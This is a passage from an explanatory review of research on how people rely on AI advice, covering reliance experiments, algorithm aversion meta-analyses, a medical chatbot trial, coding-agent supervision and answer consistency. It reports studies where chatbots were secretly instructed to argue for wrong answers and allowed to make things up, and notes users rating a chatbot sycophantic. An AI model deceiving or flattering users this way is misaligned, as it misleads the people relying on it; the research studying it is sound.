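Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone with a better than even chance of being right. People with AI advice were, on average, confident enough for answering to seem worthwhile, but their confidence was too high. On these figures, they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI.

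Reminding participants of the payment before every question helped somewhat. People with AI then declined 8% of the questions, up from 2%. In the last experiment, advice appeared automatically, as it does above the results of many search engines. When no money was at stake, people who saw the advice declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who saw none.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because it was unreliable. But participants had no way of knowing that. They presumably judged it by their experience of other chatbots, which do well on many factual questions, and nothing marked these questions as different. The experiments therefore measure how much damage an AI does when it fails without warning on questions that look ordinary. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people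 stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. If they do, much of the effect would be harmless, because they would mostly be replacing "I don't know" with correct answers.

### The same habits with a better chatbot

Whether people in these experiments relied on the AI too much or too little depends on how often it was wrong, which the researchers set. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Suppose those rates stay the same while the chatbot's accuracy changes.

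| Chatbot's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 consultations | Right answers rejected, per 100 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 4 |
| 80% | 16 | 6 |
| 95% | 4 | 7 |

Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones would be equally common if the chatbot were about 92% accurate. Above that, people who behaved the same way would reject right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. The participants also left the chat closed on nearly half of the puzzles, and they would lose more by doing that with a very accurate chatbot. People might behave differently if the chatbot were better, and one accepted error can do more harm than several rejected right answers. Still, a high rate of following wrong advice isn't enough to show that people should rely on AI less overall.

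### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, the better-known worry was that people would ignore good algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on predictions made by a human or by an algorithm, and found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. They named this algorithm aversion. MIT's *How we really judge AI* summarises the finding as people being less forgiving of errors by AI than by humans. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) later adapted the betting design to test language models.

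Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite effect, which they called algorithm appreciation, in experiments where people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail.

Two meta-analyses have since pooled the results of many earlier studies to look for a pattern. They report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of −0.50 means the average response to AI falls at about the 31st percentile of responses to humans, assuming both follow a bell curve.

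*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and didn't need an answer tailored to them. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). On this account, someone might let an AI check a spreadsheet for errors but want a person's advice about a divorce, even if they thought the AI was very capable.

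*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) found a mild average aversion to AI among consumers across 440 effects (*d* = −0.21). The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic experiments, so older laboratory results may exaggerate how much people resist chatbots today. However, only 67 of the effects concerned behaviour, and most of the others reflect what people said they thought or intended.

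People seem to like AI advice more when they don't have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people rated AI and human advice about equally when they were bystanders, but preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it. The preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

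These preferences alone don't show under-reliance. Someone who prefers a doctor to a chatbot is mistaken only if the chatbot would have served them better, and a comparison of ratings doesn't show whether it would have. Attempts to reduce aversion have the same problem. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments and found that interventions reduced aversion modestly (an effect of 0.23, on a scale similar to *d*). Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. They recommend testing, among other approaches, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, which would probably make people more likely to accept its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

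### Chatbots that knew the diagnosis and users who didn't

About one in six American adults consults a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to surveys cited by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. To test whether consulting a chatbot helps, they gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they were considering. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

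Participants were randomly assigned to use either one of three language models available in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without chatbots as for chatbot users. Both groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time.

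The models did far better when Bean and colleagues gave them the full scenario directly. The share of cases with at least one relevant condition fell in two steps:

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

About 26 points of the 60-point gap arose because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, so participants had no such suggestion to reject. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. In the other nine, the model apparently never received all the information it needed.

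The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Participants lost the remaining 34 points or so after the model had named a relevant condition. There are simpler explanations for this than distrust, though some participants may have distrusted the model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. They would have done nearly as well by picking at random from the model's suggestions. Because their lists were shorter, they would have left out some correct conditions even if they had trusted the model completely.

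At least two-fifths of the gap therefore came from poor communication. The rest came from participants rejecting advice and struggling to choose among several suggestions, but we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. Judged by outcome, participants relied too little on the models. But most don't appear to have been averse to AI, and urging them to trust it more would not have helped them decide which of its suggestions to believe.

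The gap was smaller for the choice of what to do. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, about 13 percentage points more than the participants.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, much more often than the human participants did, and their scores on a scenario did not predict human scores on it. The 2024 models are now old, and newer ones might be better at asking for missing symptoms. Only another trial with real users could establish whether that would help them.

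### What people say about trust and what they do

Many people use AI systems that they say they distrust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI, citing shallow reasoning, weak mathematics and hallucinations (fluent but false statements), but they still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, apparently because asking a person involved social barriers that asking a chatbot did not.

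In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or did not discuss it at all. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups, so higher trust in the chatbot evidently did not lead people to change their minds about how much to give.

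One reason for the mismatch, as Raees and Papangelis explain, is that trust is a broad impression of a system, while reliance involves decisions about particular cases. A lawyer who is thinking of invented citations might say in a survey that she doesn't trust AI, then use it all afternoon to tidy her prose. Her answer and her behaviour are both reasonable, but neither would predict the other well.

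Questionnaires also mix several kinds of trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence was the only kind that predicted whether people followed it. Its standardised coefficient was 0.209, compared with 0.479 for the opinion people held before talking to the AI. General personality measures seem to predict reliance even less well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's overall propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI.

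Shaw and Nave's results look like an exception. In their first experiment, people whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. Having just followed a chatbot several times might have led them to report more trust in it, which could explain some of the relationship.

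### Self-confidence, expertise and the task

A trust score also leaves out what people think of their own ability. Suppose an accountant expects a chatbot to be right on 80% of tax questions and herself on 90%, while her client expects 60% from the chatbot and 30% from himself. The client trusts the chatbot less than the accountant does but has more reason to use it. Reliance should depend on the difference between what people expect from the chatbot and from themselves, and on the effort of doing the work themselves.

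In experiments, people who are less confident in their own judgment tend to rely more on AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who were least confident in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, but they looked for it only after collecting the data, so it needs confirmation. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in planning tasks. People's submitted plans were less similar to the AI's suggested text when they were confident in their own planning, and more similar when they were confident in the AI.

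This is sensible if people know how good they are, but those who misjudge their ability also misjudge when to rely on AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

Even people who know an adviser is better than they are may not make full use of the advice. Researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca, in *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, found that people gave too much weight to their own judgement. They accepted that an adviser was usually better informed but had trouble applying that knowledge to individual decisions, which they treated as exceptions. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an older review in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate.

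Experts have more reason to trust their own judgment, but they can trust it too much. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research that found experts tend to discount even superior recommendations, while novices follow poor ones without enough scrutiny. In one of the studies it cites, experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. The used-car experiment in the previous section fits this pattern, since its participants had some experience with cars and became less accurate by overriding the AI.

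Over-reliance is therefore most likely when people know little about a subject, a wrong answer looks as plausible as a right one, and they have no strong reason to check. The film questions met all three conditions. But people also follow wrong advice that they could easily check. Anyone can verify the arithmetic in the bat-and-ball puzzle, yet most participants who got wrong advice on such puzzles followed it, even with payment and feedback. Knowledge isn't the only protection. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow its wrong advice.

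People are more likely to rely too little on a model when they consider themselves knowledgeable or when the decision feels personal. An expert who rejects one recommendation in five loses little if the model is no better than she is, but the same habit does more harm as models improve. Under-reliance may do no harm on personal decisions that have no right answer.

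## Can people learn how reliable a model is by using it?

People can learn how reliable a language model is by using it, but mainly when they promptly find out from a source other than the model whether its answers were right. In experiments without that feedback, people followed a chatbot that had been wrong every time about as readily as one that had been right every time. Even with prompt feedback, people mostly learn how often the model is right on tasks they have already tried. That knowledge transfers poorly to other tasks and doesn't let them identify which new answers are wrong.

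### Five conversations with a good or bad adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people talk with a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

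The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions on which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the chatbot always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. They ran four such experiments and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan for each in advance.

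The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 psychology students, differed only in whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

| Switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation | Helpful so far | Mixed so far | Unhelpful so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Participants were unsure of their answers to the fifth question, so many might have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the rate of switching by chance at about 40% in the first experiment. People who had just learned that the chatbot was wrong four times in a row still followed it much more often than that.

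In the third experiment, a tougher test, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the fifth conversation, they chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer. Some students saw a one-line hint giving the chatbot's answer instead of having a conversation.

| Switched from a right answer to the chatbot's wrong one | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
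|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

When people got feedback, the chatbot's record made a large difference to how persuasive it was. Without feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot was slightly more persuasive, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

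All the switches in this table are over-reliance, because the chatbot was wrong. Students who had learned from feedback that it was reliable gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had seen the same good advice without feedback. The feedback had accurately taught them how often the chatbot was right, but this left them worse off on this question because it had not improved their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

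### Noticing errors without blaming the adviser

Participants without feedback resisted false arguments more often than true ones, at least on questions where they felt sure of themselves. In the second experiment's first four conversations, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was helpful and 53% of the time if it was unhelpful. Yet by the fifth conversation they were as ready to follow the unhelpful chatbot as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

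Participants' ratings reflected the chatbots' reliability somewhat better than their behaviour did. Without feedback, they still estimated that the unhelpful chatbot had made more errors than the helpful one. With feedback, they followed the unhelpful chatbot 61% of the time in the fifth conversation, but later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

Confidence gave some protection. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated how often a participant would give in to a chatbot that disagreed with them:

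| Participant's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

People who were unsure were persuaded of a falsehood about as easily as of the truth. Confident people held on to right answers better than to wrong ones, which suggests they knew something that helped them spot a bad argument. But confidence was generally a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, where this protection is weakest.

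Participants who said they had more expertise in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, which is similar to what Shaw and Nave found in their puzzle experiments.

### Chatbots compared with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and both had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The decision-makers were American adults from an online panel, and all received feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

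A good record increased people's reliance on GPT-5 much more than their reliance on human advisers. In the fifth conversation, people switched to GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 55% of the time if it had been right in half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

The content of the messages explains this better than a preference for advice from a machine. Nobody told the participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and those talking to a human guessed no better than chance. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI were about as likely to switch as those who did not. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. When arguing for a true answer,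 human advisers still made false statements in 35% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in under 5%. Participants may have given human advisers little credit for a right answer when the reasons offered for it were bad.

Jones and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people expect software to behave more consistently than a person and so treat its record as a better guide. That expectation is reasonable for a calculator but may not be for a language model whose answers vary.

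In the first conversation, before GPT-5 had any track record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors, so a user who gets no feedback has little reason to become more cautious.

Several features of the experiments limit how far the results apply. The participants in the comparisons with and without feedback were all students at one American university. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and five short conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of use. The questions had only two options, so participants had fewer clues to an adviser's quality than they would get from, say, a date that was wrong by three centuries. The chatbot was also set up to mislead people. An ordinary chatbot makes most of its mistakes by accident and may change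 its answer when a user objects, which should make its errors easier to resist.

### Success on one task can mislead about another

Even with perfect feedback, users have to guess how a model will do on tasks they haven't tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these guesses the human generalization function. It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

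Researchers asked people to estimate the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 standard tests of language models. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their first estimate. When they did see a connection, they revised their estimates in ways that a small language model could predict.

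People's inferences from one model answer to another often fail. People who saw a model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it would get a short arithmetic sum right, but Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, got the economics question right and the sum wrong. It also solved one puzzle about football players swapping positions and failed another with nearly the same wording.

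A more capable model may even be worse for its user. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. The user soon sees that the first model is limited and uses it only for arithmetic. The user sees the second model handle the hardest topic and uses it for all three, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

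Suppose there are 30 questions on each topic. The user gets 30 right answers and no wrong ones from the weaker model, and 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones from the stronger. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, the user is better off with the weaker model, even though the stronger one can answer everything the weaker one can.

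How cautious a user should be depends on the same cost. If a mistake costs $\alpha$ times what a right answer is worth, it makes sense to use the model only when the chance of a right answer is at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

This threshold is 50% when $\alpha = 1$ and 99% when $\alpha = 99$. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well each model's performance would match people's expectations at different thresholds. GPT-4 had the best score at 50% (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

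The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the calculus example suggests. The small language model simulated the people's expectations, and the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392. Scores at that threshold also hardly reflect how many answers a model gets wrong, because they depend almost entirely on how confident people are in the wrong answers. The simulated people gave those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model had produced them. GPT-4 presumably made far fewer mistakes than the smallest models in the comparison, so a cautious user might well have come to less harm with it.

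### Why easy mistakes do so much damage

People learn more from a model's failures than from its successes. In the simulation by Vafa and colleagues, a person had a 46% chance of revising their expectations of the model after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A right answer to a basic question about colour did little to change expectations of how the model would answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

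Somebody who can't do the easy parts of a subject can rarely do the hard parts, so it is sensible to judge people by whether they fail at easy tasks. People judged machines this way before chatbots existed. Madhavan and colleagues found in 2006 that operators lost more trust in automated aids that failed at tasks the operators found easy than in aids that failed at difficult ones. In a 2024 study by Dreyfuss and Raux, cited in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), people projected human ideas of difficulty onto a language model, even though those ideas did not apply to it.

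A user who judges a model by its performance on one task can trust it too little or too much on others. Someone who sees a model miscount the words in a sentence may give up on it for translation, which it does well. Someone who sees it solve a hard physics problem may stop checking its arithmetic. A mistake on an easy task still matters when the user's own work consists of similar tasks.

More experience may not correct people's assumption that a model good at one task is also good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after they saw evidence to the contrary. In Lee and See's terms, these people's trust lacks functional specificity, meaning that it doesn't distinguish between the system's separate functions.

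The same difficulty arises with decisions that have no right answer, such as how much risk to take with savings. He et al. asked people to make a series of economic choices, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a human user's behalf, with a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that it would choose what they had chosen. People with more experience of such systems were no more accurate.

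He and colleagues describe these two errors with a simple formula:

$$\text{predicted choice} = \rho\,a + (1-\rho)\,\bar{a} + r\,b$$

Here $a$ is what the person would choose, $\bar{a}$ is the average human choice, and $b$ is the gap between the model's actual choice and that average. An accurate prediction has $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$. A higher $\rho$ means people expect the model to choose more as they would, and a lower $r$ means they underestimate how far its choice is from the human average.

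Improving a model can therefore make its users worse off. Suppose a woman with average preferences sees only a third of the gap ($r = 1/3$, $\rho = 0$). If she sets her own savings rate without much research, she will miss her ideal by 2 percentage points. A model that would set it 9 points too high looks only 3 points off to her, so she decides for herself. Its developers then halve the error to 4.5 points. She now expects an error of 1.5 points, so she lets the model decide and misses her ideal by 4.5 points instead of 2.

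### What a run of good answers proves

Suppose a user checks $n$ outputs of one kind and finds no mistakes. If the model's error rate is $p$ and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the run leaves reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

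If someone checks 30 outputs and finds no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below about 10%. With 300 error-free outputs, the limit falls to about 1%. The confidence level describes how often this method gives a correct upper limit. A model with a 10% error rate would produce 30 error-free outputs in a row only about 4% of the time.

The approximation is too rough for very short runs, but the exact figure is easy to calculate. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students saw the helpful chatbot give four right answers, after which an error rate as high as 53% is still plausible. The students were much more willing to abandon a confident answer than that record justified.

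But users rarely notice every mistake. If they notice only a share $q$ of errors, noticing none in $n$ outputs gives a weaker bound on the error rate, $3/(nq)$.

| Outputs with no noticed errors | Notices every error | Notices half | Notices one in five | Notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% | 50% | no useful bound |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

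Someone who notices only one in ten of a model's errors and has seen 30 apparently good answers has learned almost nothing about its error rate. Users can't work out $q$, the share of errors they notice, from the answers alone. They would have to check a sample of answers against an independent source and count the errors they had missed. People asking about an unfamiliar subject probably have a low $q$.

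Noticing one error should change a user's estimate of a model's error rate less than people might expect. For someone who notices every error, one mistake in 300 outputs raises the upper bound on that rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. Because this change is small, a user who gives up on the model after that mistake is reacting to how foolish it looked, or perhaps to how much harm it did.

The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. Suppose a user's 300 clean outputs are 285 edited emails and 15 legal citations. The overall bound is 1%, but the 15 citations alone support a bound of only about 18%. If the good record encourages the user to give the model more legal work, the 1% bound will no longer apply to their mix of tasks. Confidence gained on easy work is likely to lead people to try harder work, so this assumption may fail more often as trust grows.

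The model must also stay the same while people learn how reliable it is. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs without an error. At 20 outputs per working day, that takes about seven months, and the provider may well replace the model before then.

Finally, the outputs must be independent. Answers within one conversation often aren't, because a mistake in interpreting the first message may affect every later answer. Suppose the 300 outputs came from 30 conversations of ten answers each, and the answers in any one conversation were either all right or all wrong. The user would have only 30 independent observations, and the bound would be 10% instead of 1%.

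### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Programmers usually get better feedback than other users because wrong code often fails visibly. Many now use coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of one such agent, Claude Code, changed with experience.

At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

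Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, and the change would be an improvement if experienced users had learned when to pay attention.

The data are also consistent with users having learned less. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one, so switching off approvals leaves interruption as the main way to object. Turns without approvals may contain more actions, which would give users more chances to interrupt. Some interruptions had little to do with errors. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. To show that experienced users' reliance was better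 calibrated, Anthropic would need to know whether they stopped the agent when it was wrong and left it alone when it was right.

Approval habits have probably changed since then, because a mode that works longer without manual review is now the default on most plans, according to *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Knowledge of the task may matter more than time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the code had to enforce. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

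These comparisons controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences. The expertise rating may still be partly circular, because Claude based it partly on whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, which could depend on how well the session was going. But the result fits the calculation above. People who know the task will notice more of the agent's errors, so they should learn more from each session about when to rely on it.

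### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Developers can get good feedback on whether code works and still not know whether the agent is saving them time. In early 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster.

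The developers had plenty of experience with the work and had just used the AI tools on it. But a developer sees only how long a task took with AI and has to guess how long it would have taken without AI.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no change. *METR's February 2026 progress report* (2026) says its new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but the fuller account calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

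The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them unaided. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured. Developers who always use AI for such tasks may be right that it saves them time, but they no longer test this by doing some of the tasks without it.

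## Does seeing a model's answers vary help people judge them?

Seeing a model's answers vary makes people more cautious about relying on it, but experiments have not shown that it helps them much to tell right answers from wrong ones. Asking a question again is still an appealing test because it needs no expertise or outside source. Chat products mostly leave users to repeat the question themselves, though Google's Bard, an early exception, could return three responses at once.

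If a question has one right answer and a model gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Matching answers can also be wrong, and how likely that is depends on why the model makes mistakes.

### Random errors and repeated ones

Suppose each answer has a 70% chance of being right, whatever the others were. Someone who asks three times and takes the majority answer will be right whenever at least two of the three are:

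$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

That beats the 70% from a single answer, and a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. These errors come from random sampling, so sampling again often corrects them.

Suppose that on another question the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. Three answers will all be that wrong answer 86% of the time ($0.95^3$), and ten will all be that wrong answer 60% of the time. The error is systematic because the model draws every answer from the same scores. Asking again will usually miss an error this stable, though it can expose errors that change from one answer to the next.

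Real models make both errors that repeat across samples and errors that vary. For example, a model answering 100 two-option questions might pick the right answer 95% of the time on 80 of them, the wrong answer 95% of the time on ten, and either answer with equal probability on the last ten. A user who can't tell these groups apart might accept an answer only if every sample agrees.

| Answers sampled per question | Questions on which all agree | Share of those that are wrong |
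|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 80 | 12% |
| 10 | 54 | 11% |

Three samples cut the error rate by about a third. Going from three to ten barely lowers it further, because the model repeats nearly all the remaining errors from sample to sample. It also leads the user to reject the model's answers to another 26 questions, which the model mostly gets right. No number of samples would bring the error rate below 11%. Disagreement is more informative here than agreement, since the first answer is wrong 43% of the time when the three conflict.

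Developers can also lower a model's temperature, which makes its answers agree more often without making the model more accurate. If a model chooses between two single-token answers and gives one of them 70% of the time at temperature 1, it gives that answer 84% of the time at temperature 0.5. The chance that three samples all give it rises from 34% to 60%, whether or not it is true. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Mistral's models, which produced more false answers with high certainty at 0.5 than at 1.

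Rewording a question is a somewhat different test from repeating it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rewords the question from errors that recur in any wording. A user may therefore learn more by rewording than by repeating, but rewording would not reveal the errors that recur.

### Conflicting passages about Nobel prizes

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 20 questions to find out how a model's answers differ. They asked each question twice, then either rephrased it or asked whether the answer was correct. They sorted the differences into five kinds.

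| Kind of inconsistency | What differs between two answers |
|---|---|
| Main answer | The answer itself and all its supporting details |
| Detail volume | One answer has more supporting details |
| Detail content | The main answer is the same, but the details are different |
| Detail expansion | The details are the same, but one answer says more about some of them |
| Paraphrasing | Only the wording |

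Paraphrasing was the most common kind of variation, so a user who asks the same question twice will often have to sort through harmless changes in wording to find out whether the answers conflict on the facts.

Lee and colleagues then gave 252 people one, two or three passages on which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Correct passages named the United Kingdom and incorrect ones named Germany, and the researchers edited them to be otherwise as similar as possible. They varied how many correct and incorrect passages each person saw. Participants answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's capacity.

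People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity lower, by about 0.16 standard deviations after adjustment for other factors. Their comprehension scores were about the same as everyone else's before adjustment and 0.13 standard deviations higher after it. They did better on the main answer and on a detail whose wording varied, but not on a detail that was the same in every passage. Some said the conflict had made them stop and think.

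The evidence for the comprehension gain is weaker than the evidence for the drop in perceived capacity. The comprehension scores evidently measured whether people gave the true answer, so someone who read only incorrect passages and understood them perfectly would still score badly. The researchers adjusted for the share of correct passages, but every set that mixed correct and incorrect passages was inconsistent and every other set was consistent. This gives little basis for separating the effect of conflict from the effect of having both correct and incorrect information.

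Conflict between two passages was associated with higher comprehension, but conflict among three brought no reliable gain. When Lee and colleagues resampled their data to imitate models of different accuracy, two passages gave better comprehension than one at every level from 50% to 98%, while three gave worse comprehension until accuracy approached 100%. They suspect that people given three passages skimmed them and accepted the majority answer. One participant felt confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". The researchers recommend showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate.

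They also recorded what people did when their own first answer differed from the AI's, which bears more directly on reliance. Adding up their counts gives:

| | Adopted the AI's right answer | Adopted the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or all passages agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two passages against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Seeing conflicting answers made people less willing to adopt the majority answer, but by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. The groups were small and everyone had the same question, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

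This caution might still be useful with a real model. In the experiment, conflict didn't indicate whether the majority was right, because the researchers had made right and wrong majorities equally common. But in the imaginary set of 100 questions above, the majority of three answers is wrong about 28% of the time when the answers conflict and 12% when they agree. Users who reacted to conflict as these participants did would avoid about 1.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and turn down about 3.5 right ones. This is worthwhile if they then check the answers they turn down, or if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good.

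### Ten answers side by side

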